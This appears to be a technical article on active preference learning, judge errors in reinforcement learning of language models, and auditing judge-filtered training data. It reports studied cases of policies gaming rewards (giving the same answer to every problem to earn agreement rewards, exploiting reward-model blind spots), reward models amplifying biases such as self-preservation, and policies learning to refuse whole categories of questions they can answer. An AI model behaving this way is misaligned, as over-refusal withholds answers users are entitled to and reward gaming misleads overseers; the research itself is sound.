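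$$\hat{L}(h) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\ell_i(h)}{p_i}$$

where $\ell_i(h)$ is the loss of $h$ on item $i$. An item enters $S$ with probability $p_i$ and then counts $1/p_i$ times, so the estimate is unbiased, like the averages that PURE and LURE compute for a fixed pool.

Suppose the learner on the line requests labels for only one in twenty of the points in group 2. About 100 of the 2,000 points belong to that group, so the learner gets about five labels there and gives each a weight of 20. Together they count as 100 points, the group's proper share. These weighted labels are enough to show that a threshold in group 3 has an error of about 5% and that moving it to the left of group 2 would halve the error.

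Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this works for any data distribution as long as no $p_t$ falls below some minimum $p_{\min}$. With $N$ candidate classifiers, there is a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ that every estimated loss is within

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}} \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of the true loss. The margin shrinks as $T$ grows, so the learner eventually finds the best classifier. A low minimum makes the guarantee weak, however. The bound allows the learner to need up to $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary learning, which is 800 times for a minimum of 0.05. In their experiments, which used more careful rules for setting $p_t$, active learning needed substantially fewer labels than ordinary learning.

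Van Tulder and Loog describe a later rule that makes the difference from uncertainty sampling especially clear. For each new item, the algorithm finds the best classifier that gives the item the opposite label from the current classifier. If that classifier fits the existing labels almost as well as the current one, the algorithm is likely to request the item's label. On the line, a threshold to the left of group 2 fits the first five labels perfectly, so the algorithm would certainly request the label of a point in group 2 if it came next.

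### Label savings for language models

A neural reward model has too many plausible versions to list, so researchers approximate them with an ensemble. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attach 100 small networks to one reward model. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the algorithm requests feedback on the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, it chose "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would have taught the model almost nothing.

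A 9-billion-parameter policy using fewer than 20,000 choices matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. Extrapolating from fitted curves, Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices. How the pairs are selected accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, since their method also updates both models after every batch of 64 prompts. A version that made the same frequent updates but selected pairs at random also did much better than the conventional pipeline.

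The 100 networks share most of their parameters, so they could all be confident about the same mistake, and the algorithm would then avoid the comparison that could correct it. However, the method collects one comparison for every training prompt, so no kind of prompt disappears from the data. Asghari and colleagues suggest selecting prompts as a next step. That could reduce the number of labels needed even further, but it would remove this protection unless every prompt kept some chance of selection.

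They tested the policy on 1,000 new prompts, but a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for people in the experiment and also scored the test. If that model has a blind spot, a policy that learns to exploit it gets a higher score. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which selects data for DPO, also uses a reward model to label new answers and reports performance as average reward. Shen, Sun and Ton also used existing reward models in place of annotators.

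Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a more independent test in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. They train a model to score each step of a mathematical solution, and a stronger reasoning model labels only the solutions about which the model being trained is most uncertain. This matched or beat ordinary training with half the annotations. They then used the same filter to select 60% of more than a million solutions. The resulting model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench and 65.5% on PRMBench, two outside benchmarks, the best results for a model of its size. The filter did not choose the benchmark problems, so these scores are good evidence that it did no great harm overall. The model could still be confidently wrong about a rare kind of step without much effect on its average score.

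*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active with random selection for DPO on policies of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection did not consistently improve win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Tests on seven standard benchmarks also revealed damage that the win rates did not show. With a weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting point while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

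Active selection did help one fragile model. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with that weak judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.35 points with random selection and 0.39 with active selection. The larger drop reflects the collapse of some runs, so active selection mainly made training more stable.

These results do not rule out savings from other selection rules. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which selects the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues instead for selecting near-ties, which it treats as the most informative pairs.

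### When the policy writes the answers

Whatever the selection rule, people can compare only the answers they are given, and the policy being trained usually writes them. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that if the policy's better answers also tend to share some irrelevant or harmful feature, the reward model can learn to favour that feature too. This happens because people choose those answers for their quality, but the label does not record why.

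This follows from the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference in reward between two answers. Suppose the reward depends on quality, with weight $\beta_q$, and on the feature, with weight $\beta_b$. Suppose also that in every comparison, one answer is better by one unit of quality and is the only one with the feature. The difference in reward is then always $\beta_q + \beta_b$, so weights of 2 and 0 fit the labels as well as weights of 1 and 1. A comparison between two equally good answers, only one of which has the feature, would distinguish these two sets of weights. D-optimal design would rank that comparison highly, but it can only select from pairs that have already been written.

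In the main experiment, the feature was the presence of the keyword "AI" in an answer. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers in place of human annotators. In pairs with otherwise similar content, it ranked the version without the keyword higher 79.4% of the time. But in 41.21% of the training pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the lower-ranked answer did. In a survey of human annotators, the shares were 36.05% and 1.31%.

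The reward model trained on these pairs gave the keyword version a higher score in 76.9% of pairs with similar content. Reinforcement learning with PPO then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%, and so did DPO. Picking the highest-scoring of sixteen answers raised it from 20% to 60%. This kind of selection also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation. The share still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% when the link between quality and the keyword was weak, but it did not rise when there was almost no link.

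Hahm and colleagues also tried three reward models designed to resist this kind of error. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, InfoRM is meant to discard irrelevant information, and RRM uses additional training pairs to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The table shows the results after PPO, with win rates measured against the starting policy.

| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the keyword | Win rate |
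|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | Above 0.9 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The two that limited the bias also limited the improvement in quality. Retraining the reward model on the latest policy's answers had largely stopped the amplification by the fifth round, because most new pairs had the keyword in both answers and so did not train the reward model to favour it. But the win rate also rose more slowly than before.

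An independent reward model is not enough either. Four external reward models preferred the version without the keyword when content was similar, but using them to select answers still increased the keyword's share because the policy's best answers contained it. The bias can also spread to other models through the preference data. When two ordinary models were trained with reward models built on the biased comparisons, the keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Such spread is a concern wherever developers reuse one model's comparisons to train another.

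Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their policy. They leave open whether ordinary training produces links strong enough to cause the same problem.

### When users respond to only some answers

Developers can also learn from what users do with an answer, such as copying or sharing it. This costs much less than asking for ratings, but most users do nothing, even when they like the answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models users as copying an answer only when they both like it and are inclined to act.

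Suppose users like 70% of factual answers and 70% of conversational ones. If they copy half of the factual answers they like but 5% of the conversational ones, they copy 35% of all factual answers and 3.5% of all conversational ones. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would rate the conversational answers ten times lower, although users like both kinds equally.

The proposed method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability $m$ that the user likes an answer and the probability $t$ that the user is inclined to act. An uncopied answer then belongs to one of three hidden groups: liked without action, disliked without action, or disliked by a user who would have copied a good answer. The probability that the user liked it anyway is

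$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{m(1-t)}{1 - mt}$$

In the example, this is 54% for factual answers and 69% for conversational ones. Training counts each uncopied answer as liked in that proportion. For factual answers, the 35% that users copied plus 54% of the remaining 65% gives the correct total of 70% liked.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets with real ratings, from which they simulated users who respond to only some answers. The table shows how well each method predicted the original ratings, measured by $R^2$.

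| Dataset | Uncopied means disliked | Importance weights | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Importance weights alone helped little, and on HelpSteer they made the predictions worse. They adjust for how often users act, but an uncopied answer still counts as disliked. ImplicitRM corrects for both problems, though it is only modestly better than the best earlier method. It also assumes that a copy always means approval, which is false when a user clicks by accident.

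Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the copy rate determines only the product of $m$ and $t$. A rate of 3.5% fits users who like 70% of answers and act on 5% of those, but it fits users who like 5% and act on 70% of those equally well. The objective treats the two estimates symmetrically, so swapping them does not change the fit. Developers need other information to tell these cases apart, such as explicit ratings from a random sample of users.

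## How a judge's doubt about a category becomes a rule in the model

An evaluator's mistakes matter most when they change how the policy handles prompts outside the training set. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs. A wrong verdict on a single answer had little effect on how the policy answered other questions. But when a judge rejected most of the right answers in a category, the policy stopped answering new questions from that category, although it still knew the answers.

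### How the experiment works

Two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earns a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. With an accurate evaluator, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the policy is right more than half the time. Each run trains a policy with GRPO on 750 questions from one of three public datasets, with eight rollouts per question, and then tests it on about 750 others. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

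The evaluator is an answer key in some runs and one of five judges, each about the same size as the policies, in others. These judges are given only the question and the answer, and they estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Two other evaluators are Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is a much stronger model, and a judge that is also given the reference answer. Yue and Vance also built artificial evaluators and chose their errors by hand.

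A judge accepts an answer if its estimate is high enough, so raising the threshold makes it stricter. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepts 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, and the policies learn to answer almost every question. On PopQA, which contains the questions about capitals discussed below, Llama then gives 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the *key-matched* setting, a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does, and at the strictest setting it accepts 35%.

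A strict judge has to reject many right answers, however much it knows. If a share $a$ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it rejects at least

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{A}{a}\right)$$

of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's answers on PopQA are right, so the minimum is 23% at the key-matched setting, where the judge accepts 64%, and 58% at the strictest. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but its strictest setting required more than 0.98.

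### Verdicts on single answers

Lenient judges reward some wrong answers, and the policy memorises many of them. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The contrast was clearer with an artificial evaluator that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions and 35% to 36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance. The policy sees each training question about five times, and memorisation grew with these repetitions rather than with the number of training steps.

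Correct verdicts hardly carried over to the trained policy either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a rule applied to the untrained one. Under the rule, the untrained policy answers every question 32 times and abstains where its answers agree least, as often as the trained policy abstains. On their scale of true reward, answering every question correctly earns 100 and abstaining on every question earns 50. Training with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the rule. Training with Sonnet as judge scored 0.3 points higher, and training with the judge that had reference answers scored 1.0 higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. Training still saves computation, because the trained policy answers each question once instead of 32 times.

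The policy answers new questions without the evaluator, so it has to rely on its own confidence and on whatever it can recognise in the question. Yue and Vance followed individual answers and estimate that an evaluator's knowledge adds about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. An evaluator's preference for a form of answer carries over more. When an evaluator rewarded long answers, the policy also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

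These results depend on the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Without it, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and Llama's accuracy fell by about half in two runs with a lenient judge.

### Twelve answers about former states

The judges often rejected answers that named the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Only 17 of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for such a capital. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

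Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the Qwen judge, it refused to name 98% of those 187 capitals and 1% of the present-day ones.

The other three judges tested at this setting had similar effects. Across all four, Llama refused 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Qwen policy refused 53% to 82%. The judges' strictness explains part of this. When an answer key rejected right answers at random, often enough to make the policies abstain as often overall as they did with the judges, Llama refused 50% of these capitals and the Qwen policy refused 19%.

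To test whether the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance built evaluators that copied a judge's rejections on the training questions. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers.

| Copied judge and setting | Former-state answers rejected | Refusals by Llama | Refusals by Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, strictest | 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| Mistral, strictest | 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
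| Mistral, strictest | 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| Mistral, strictest | 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen, key-matched | 0 of 12 | 5% | Not tested |
| Qwen, key-matched | 12 of 12 | 90% | Not tested |

The refusal rates are for former-state capitals that the policy knew but never saw in training. The key-matched test is more convincing than the stricter test. Its refusal rates were 79% to 100% in the three runs with all twelve answers rejected, and 0% to 13% in the three with all twelve accepted. In the stricter test, the two Llama runs with no rejections had refusal rates of 9% and 54%, so their average of 31% is imprecise.

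The judges had less consistent effects at the key-matched setting. Llama refused to answer 42% of the questions about capitals of former states after training with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, but only 3% with Gemma and 7% with OLMo. Refusal rates in separate runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68%. A developer could reasonably choose this setting, because with the Qwen and Mistral judges it gave nearly the same true reward as the lenient threshold and about a third as many wrong answers.

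### Why the policy learns a rule

Suppose the model correctly answers "Rome" in seven of eight rollouts and says "I don't know" in the eighth, and the judge rejects only the correct answers. The abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct answer gets −0.38, so the update makes abstaining more likely.

In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, systematic false negatives only delayed learning. The policy could still earn the full reward by writing the same correct answer in another form. Here, rewording "Rome" does not help if the judge doubts the fact itself, while "I don't know" always earns half the reward.

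The policy can generalise to new questions only if it can distinguish those that resemble the questions whose answers were rejected. Yue and Vance tested this by rejecting most right answers to certain types of PopQA question, such as those asking for a particular kind of fact. Between 77% and 87% of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones, depending on the estimate. When they instead rejected answers to a random half of the questions of every type, about 3% carried over.

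Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a mathematical explanation of why such patterns matter. Each prompt contributes a gradient vector, and the update is their sum. If the errors on $B$ prompts produce vectors $v_i$ with root-mean-square length $\ell$ and average pairwise alignment $\kappa$, then

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\right\|^2 = B\ell^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\kappa\big)$$

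Unrelated errors have an alignment near zero, so the length of their sum grows as $\sqrt{B}$. When errors share a direction, that length eventually grows in proportion to $B$, as the useful part of the update does. With $B = 256$ prompts, an alignment of only 0.04 makes the combined error more than three times as long as with no alignment.

Wilson and colleagues confirmed the difference between random and rule-based errors on mathematics problems by reversing 20% of the correct rewards. Random reversals left the expected direction of the update unchanged. When they chose the reversals by a rule, rejecting the longest right answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the corrupted and the correct update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. A judge that rejects the capitals of former states also follows a rule across prompts, so its rejections probably change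 the direction of the update too, although nobody has measured this in the experiments on capitals.

### Refusing answers the judge would accept

The policy's refusals depend more on the category than the judge's rejections do. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, and the Qwen policy refused 31% to 58%. With present-day states, the policy refused less often than the judge rejected correct answers. The OLMo judge rejected 46% of the present-day capitals that Llama got right and 84% of the former-state ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused only 5% of the present-day capitals it knew but 89% of the former-state ones.

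Training therefore turned a difference of degree into a nearly yes-or-no distinction for Llama. The Qwen policy was less extreme. Its refusal rate for former-state capitals was below the judge's rejection rate in most cases, though it declined to give many answers that the judge would have accepted.

The policies could still name most of the capitals they had refused. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" as a reply, Llama gave the right answer for 95% of the former-state capitals it had refused, and Qwen did so for 90%. Most of these answers matched the ones the policies gave before training.

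The judges had also rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", and policies trained with the strictest judges learned to refuse many such questions. Yue and Vance tested this on 2,569 new PopQA questions. Of the country questions that Llama had answered correctly and almost unanimously before training, it refused 83% after training with the strictest judges, 42% after equally strict random rejections, and 3% after training with the answer key. For the Qwen policy, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. At Llama's key-matched setting, however, the judges caused no clear loss beyond that from random rejections, so the evidence for this category is limited to very strict judges.

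### Why accuracy and abstention rates hide the loss

Strict judges changed which questions the policies refused much more than how many they refused. Across the new questions from all three datasets, policies trained with the strictest judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate. On PopQA, the judges caused more refusals in the categories they trusted least and fewer in several others, such as occupations.

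A model can also stop answering a small category of questions without changing an average much. Only 11 of the 750 regular test questions from PopQA asked for the capital of a former state and had an answer Llama knew. Refusing all 11 would raise the abstention rate by 1.5 percentage points and lower the true reward by 0.7.

In the key-matched test, where Llama refused either 5% or 90% of the unseen former-state capitals, the two groups of policies abstained on 8% and 6% of the regular test questions and earned average rewards of 74.1 and 71.4 according to the answer key. Someone comparing the groups would notice a difference, but a developer who had trained only a policy from the second group would have no reason to suspect a problem with capitals. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by category before training and the policy's refusals by category afterwards.

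### Why a jury keeps a shared doubt

A majority vote among five judges does not help if most of them reject the same right answers. On PopQA, when one judge at the strictest setting rejected a right answer, at least two of the three judges compared with it also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A jury of five that accepted 35% of answers was better than its members at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. The resulting policies refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known.

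Other studies find that judges' errors overlap in general. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 in a bank of ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate and obtained 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

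Better judges' mistakes are not necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. More votes from one model add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from the same small model instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

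These averages do not show whether judges share a doubt about a particular category. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

A jury might still help by allowing a looser setting. Yue and Vance relaxed their jury until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges that accept half of all answers. The relaxed jury rejected two of the twelve former-state answers for the Qwen policy and four for Llama, while the single judges rejected between four and eight. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with the relaxed jury, so their negative result applies only to a jury as strict as the strictest single judges.

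### Rewarding the untrained policy's own vote

Since an evaluator's knowledge adds so little on new questions, Yue and Vance tried an evaluator with no outside knowledge. Before training, the policy answers each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agree, that answer becomes the key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward. The policy generates 24,000 short answers for these votes, which do not change during training.

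The table gives the true reward on new questions. The *calibration point* in the last column is the number of agreeing samples at which the policy's answers are right half the time.

| Policy and dataset | Own vote | Answer key | Calibration point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 71.2 | 71.4 | 13 of 32 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 65.9 | 69.3 | 29 of 32 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 57.7 | 55.1 | 23 of 32 |
| Llama, PopQA | 82.9 | 83.7 | 8 of 32 |
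| Llama, TriviaQA | 80.5 | 81.0 | 16 of 32 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 60.9 | 59.8 | 14 of 32 |

The own vote scored 0.2 points below the answer key on average. It also kept most of the former-state capitals, with the Qwen policy refusing 9% of them and the Llama policy 11%.

The comparison on NQ-open makes the model's own vote look better than it is because the answer key, which compares strings, rejects 37% to 39% of right answers. In four of the six Qwen runs with this key, the policy ended up refusing every question, and the 55.1 in the table is the average of the other two. The false rejections affected all kinds of questions, so the policy learned to refuse in general rather than to avoid one category.

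Rewarding a policy by its own vote fails when the policy is overconfident. On TriviaQA, when 20 to 25 of the Qwen policy's 32 answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time. The vote still rewarded it, so the policy learned to answer too often. Raising the requirement to 27 agreeing answers brought the reward back to the level reached with the answer key.

A requirement that is too strict makes the model refuse too often. When all 32 answers had to agree, the Qwen policy refused 24% of the questions about former-state capitals, and the Llama policy refused 59%. Choosing the requirement therefore takes some labelled questions, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. With 100 labels, estimates of the calibration point for the Qwen policy on TriviaQA mostly fell between 15 and 31.

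A better evaluator is still worth using when one is available. Judging with Sonnet gained 2.0 points more on average than using the policy's own vote, and using the judge with reference answers gained 3.1 more. Neither caused the policies to refuse questions about capitals they knew.

### Why fixed votes do not collapse

Rewards for self-agreement have led to collapse in other experiments, including those without an admission gate, usually because the policy can change the majority vote that determines its reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a policy earned rewards for matching the majority of its current answers to mathematics problems. It improved at first, then learned to give almost the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a policy that worked towards the correct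 answer in its reasoning, then gave 0 as the final answer to every problem shown. Since all its rollouts agreed, each earned the full reward.

This strategy does not work with votes recorded before training, because the recorded answers differ from question to question. When Shafayat and colleagues used majority answers from the untrained model, training remained stable and the model performed about as well as it did with changing votes. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the questions also came from existing datasets, so no proposer could learn to write questions that suited the reward.

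Fixed votes work less well when the policy is meant to find better answers during training. Wilson and colleagues examined a policy after 20 steps of training on mathematics. Votes from the current policy gave 98% of the useful part of the update that correct labels would have produced, while votes from the untrained policy gave 63%. This is probably less of a problem for learning when to abstain, because the policy mainly needs to learn how reliable its existing answers are.

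### How far the results extend

All these results come from short factual answers and fairly small policies. Both lost categories are from PopQA, and Yue and Vance wrote the list of capitals after noticing the judges' doubts in the training data. Most comparisons use two to six runs. In another 446 runs with three smaller models, rejections also carried over to new questions, but more weakly.

Yue and Vance tried to extend the work to safety refusals, but the results were inconclusive. Two untrained models answered 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the answers. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so the task could not test the mechanism, and Yue and Vance did not train a policy on it. It is unknown whether a judge's doubts spread in the same way in essays, advice or long conversations.

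### If the judge also chose the questions

In these experiments, the judge scored the answers but did not choose the questions. Yue and Vance did not test a judge that did both, so we can only infer what would happen.

Suppose a developer samples answers from the untrained policy and drops every question on which the judge accepts none of them. At the strictest setting, a judge's verdicts depend mostly on the question rather than the answer, so the questions about most of the eleven rejected capitals would probably disappear from the training set. The policy would then not wrongly learn to refuse such questions. It would probably still answer "Rome" after training, because the judge would still reward answers to other questions about capitals.

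Llama did not answer five of the 17 former-state questions correctly, and those five could have taught it when to abstain. A strict judge would probably reject its wrong answers to them as well, so the filter would remove these questions too. The policy might then keep guessing the capitals of former states it does not know.

The harm from losing a category this way depends on what the policy can already do. It is probably small for capitals that Llama knows, but larger for the unsolvable math problems in the earlier example, which the policy has to learn to recognise. Losing those problems would also be harder to detect, because the policy would not start refusing questions it used to answer, and a count of the judge's rejections in the filtered data would no longer include them.

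Dynamic sampling could have the opposite effect, since it drops only groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. A group with seven rejected answers and one "I don't know" has rewards of 0 and 0.5, so it stays in the batch and teaches the policy to refuse. If the judge rejects every answer to a question, about 34% of groups of eight contain both rewards when the policy abstains 5% of the time, and about 83% do when it abstains 20% of the time. At first, the filter would keep these questions more often as the policy learned to refuse them.

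## How to audit a training set that an imperfect judge has filtered

A developer can find out which prompts a judge wrongly removed only if the removed prompts were saved, and storing them costs little.

### What to keep

An audit needs four records for every prompt in the pool, including the rejected ones:

- the prompt, along with its rollouts and their verdicts if the filter used a pass rate;
- the judge's score;
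- the judge's exact version, instructions and threshold;
- the prompt's chance of selection.

The rollouts matter because a person who reads only the prompt may find nothing wrong with it and not know why the filter removed it.

The judge's version matters because two judges can produce different results from the same instructions. When Liu and colleagues trained one model with the same rubrics under five different judges, its HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. The untrained model scored 0.257, so the spread between judges (0.043) was larger than the gain from training with the worst judge (0.039).

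A prompt's chance of selection depends on the filter's rule. If the filter keeps any prompt with at least one accepted rollout out of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 has a 57% chance of being kept. With a fixed cutoff on a stored score, every prompt's chance is either 0 or 1, so LURE and similar weights work only if the filter also keeps a random share, such as 1%, of the prompts it would otherwise reject.

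### Why checking the kept prompts is not enough

Verification bias is the medical term for the mistake of checking only what a test has accepted. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, explains it with the example of prostate cancer screening. Doctors measure a protein called PSA in men's blood and recommend a biopsy only if the level is above a threshold, so researchers know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

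According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive cases overstates a test's *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients it detects, and understates its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this error, called verification bias, in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

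Human review provides the reference standard for assessing the judge's decisions. If people review only the prompts the judge kept, they can measure how many of those are bad, but they cannot find good prompts that the judge wrongly removed.

Examining the pages a filter rejected can reveal a lot about the filter, as an audit of C4 shows. C4 is a large collection of English web pages for training language models, and its makers dropped any page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the excluded pages and sorted them into 50 clusters by content. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The word list also removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The paper recommends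 that documentation of a filtered dataset also describe what the filter excluded.

An audit that breaks its results down by category also has to check the category labels. The dialect figures depend on an automatic classifier that later work found unreliable. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues had native speakers read C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled as African American Language. The readers recognised its features in 45% of the texts with classifier scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those with scores above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. The exact removal rates are therefore doubtful, although most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested favoured White Mainstream English.

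An audit can also lead developers to change a filter before training. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes such an audit for a cybersecurity model. The developers drew 1,000 random documents from the raw data, had a strong language model label them, and compared the labels with each filter's decisions. Some filters were discarding pages from standard databases of software vulnerabilities and attack techniques, so the developers dropped most of their simple rule-based filters. Because the reference labels came from a language model, the audit could still have missed any mistakes that the model and the filters shared.

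### A worked audit

Suppose a judge keeps 20,000 of 100,000 prompts. People check 400 random rejects and find that 40 of them should have stayed. That is 10% of the sample, so the best estimate is that the judge wrongly removed 8,000 of its 80,000 rejects. The 95% interval is

$$80{,}000 \times \left(0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}}\right)$$

or roughly 5,650 to 10,350 prompts. The width depends almost entirely on the number of checks, not the size of the pool, so 400 checks would give nearly the same percentages for a pool ten times as large.

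People also check 400 of the kept prompts and find 20 bad ones. Each checked prompt then represents a different number of prompts in the pool:

| Judge's decision | Prompts in pool | Checked | Good ones found | Weight | Estimated good prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 20,000 | 400 | 380 | 50 | 19,000 |
| Rejected | 80,000 | 400 | 40 | 200 | 8,000 |

The weight is one divided by the chance that someone checks the prompt. With these weights, the auditor estimates that 27% of the pool is good and that the judge keeps 70% of the good prompts. Without the weights, the estimates would be 53% and 90%. Medical researchers call this correction the Begg and Greenes method. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the method uses the proportions among checked patients to estimate how many unchecked patients have the disease. It works here because people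 choose at random which kept prompts and which rejected prompts to check.

The correction is less useful when people find very few mistakes among the rejects. If they had found two instead of 40, the estimate would be 400 wrongly removed prompts, with an interval from about 50 to 1,400. The simulation study of verification bias warns about this situation.

The people who check can also be wrong, and because most rejected prompts are bad, even a low error rate produces many false findings. If people mistakenly approve one in twenty of the bad prompts, about 19 of the 40 findings are false and the true number of wrongful removals is nearer 4,200. A second person should recheck the 40, and the labelling form should hide the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a form that displayed the verdict, and acknowledges that this pulls people's labels towards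 the judge's.

### Sampling by category

A random sample gives a good estimate of the total but can easily miss a small category. If 200 of the 80,000 rejects are problems without a solution, a sample of 400 contains one of them on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Even if one does turn up, it is a single finding among 40, which is not enough to show a pattern.

The auditor should therefore also draw a separate sample from each category. Suppose people check 60 of the 200 prompts and find that the judge wrongly removed 54. That 90% error rate suggests that it wrongly removed about 180 prompts in the category. These barely change the total of 8,000, but they are nearly all the prompts from which the policy could learn to recognise an unsolvable problem.

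A category sample with no mistakes still leaves some uncertainty. If the true share of mistakes is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ checks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. After 60 checks without a mistake, the limit is 5%, which means at most about ten wrongly removed prompts in the category of 200. Lowering it to 1% in a large category would take 300 checks.

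Useful categories include the subject, the form of the correct answer, the language, the source of the prompt and the judge's score. Clustering the prompts by content, as the C4 audit did, can suggest others. Some random checks are still necessary, because a judge may fail on a kind of prompt that nobody thought to list.

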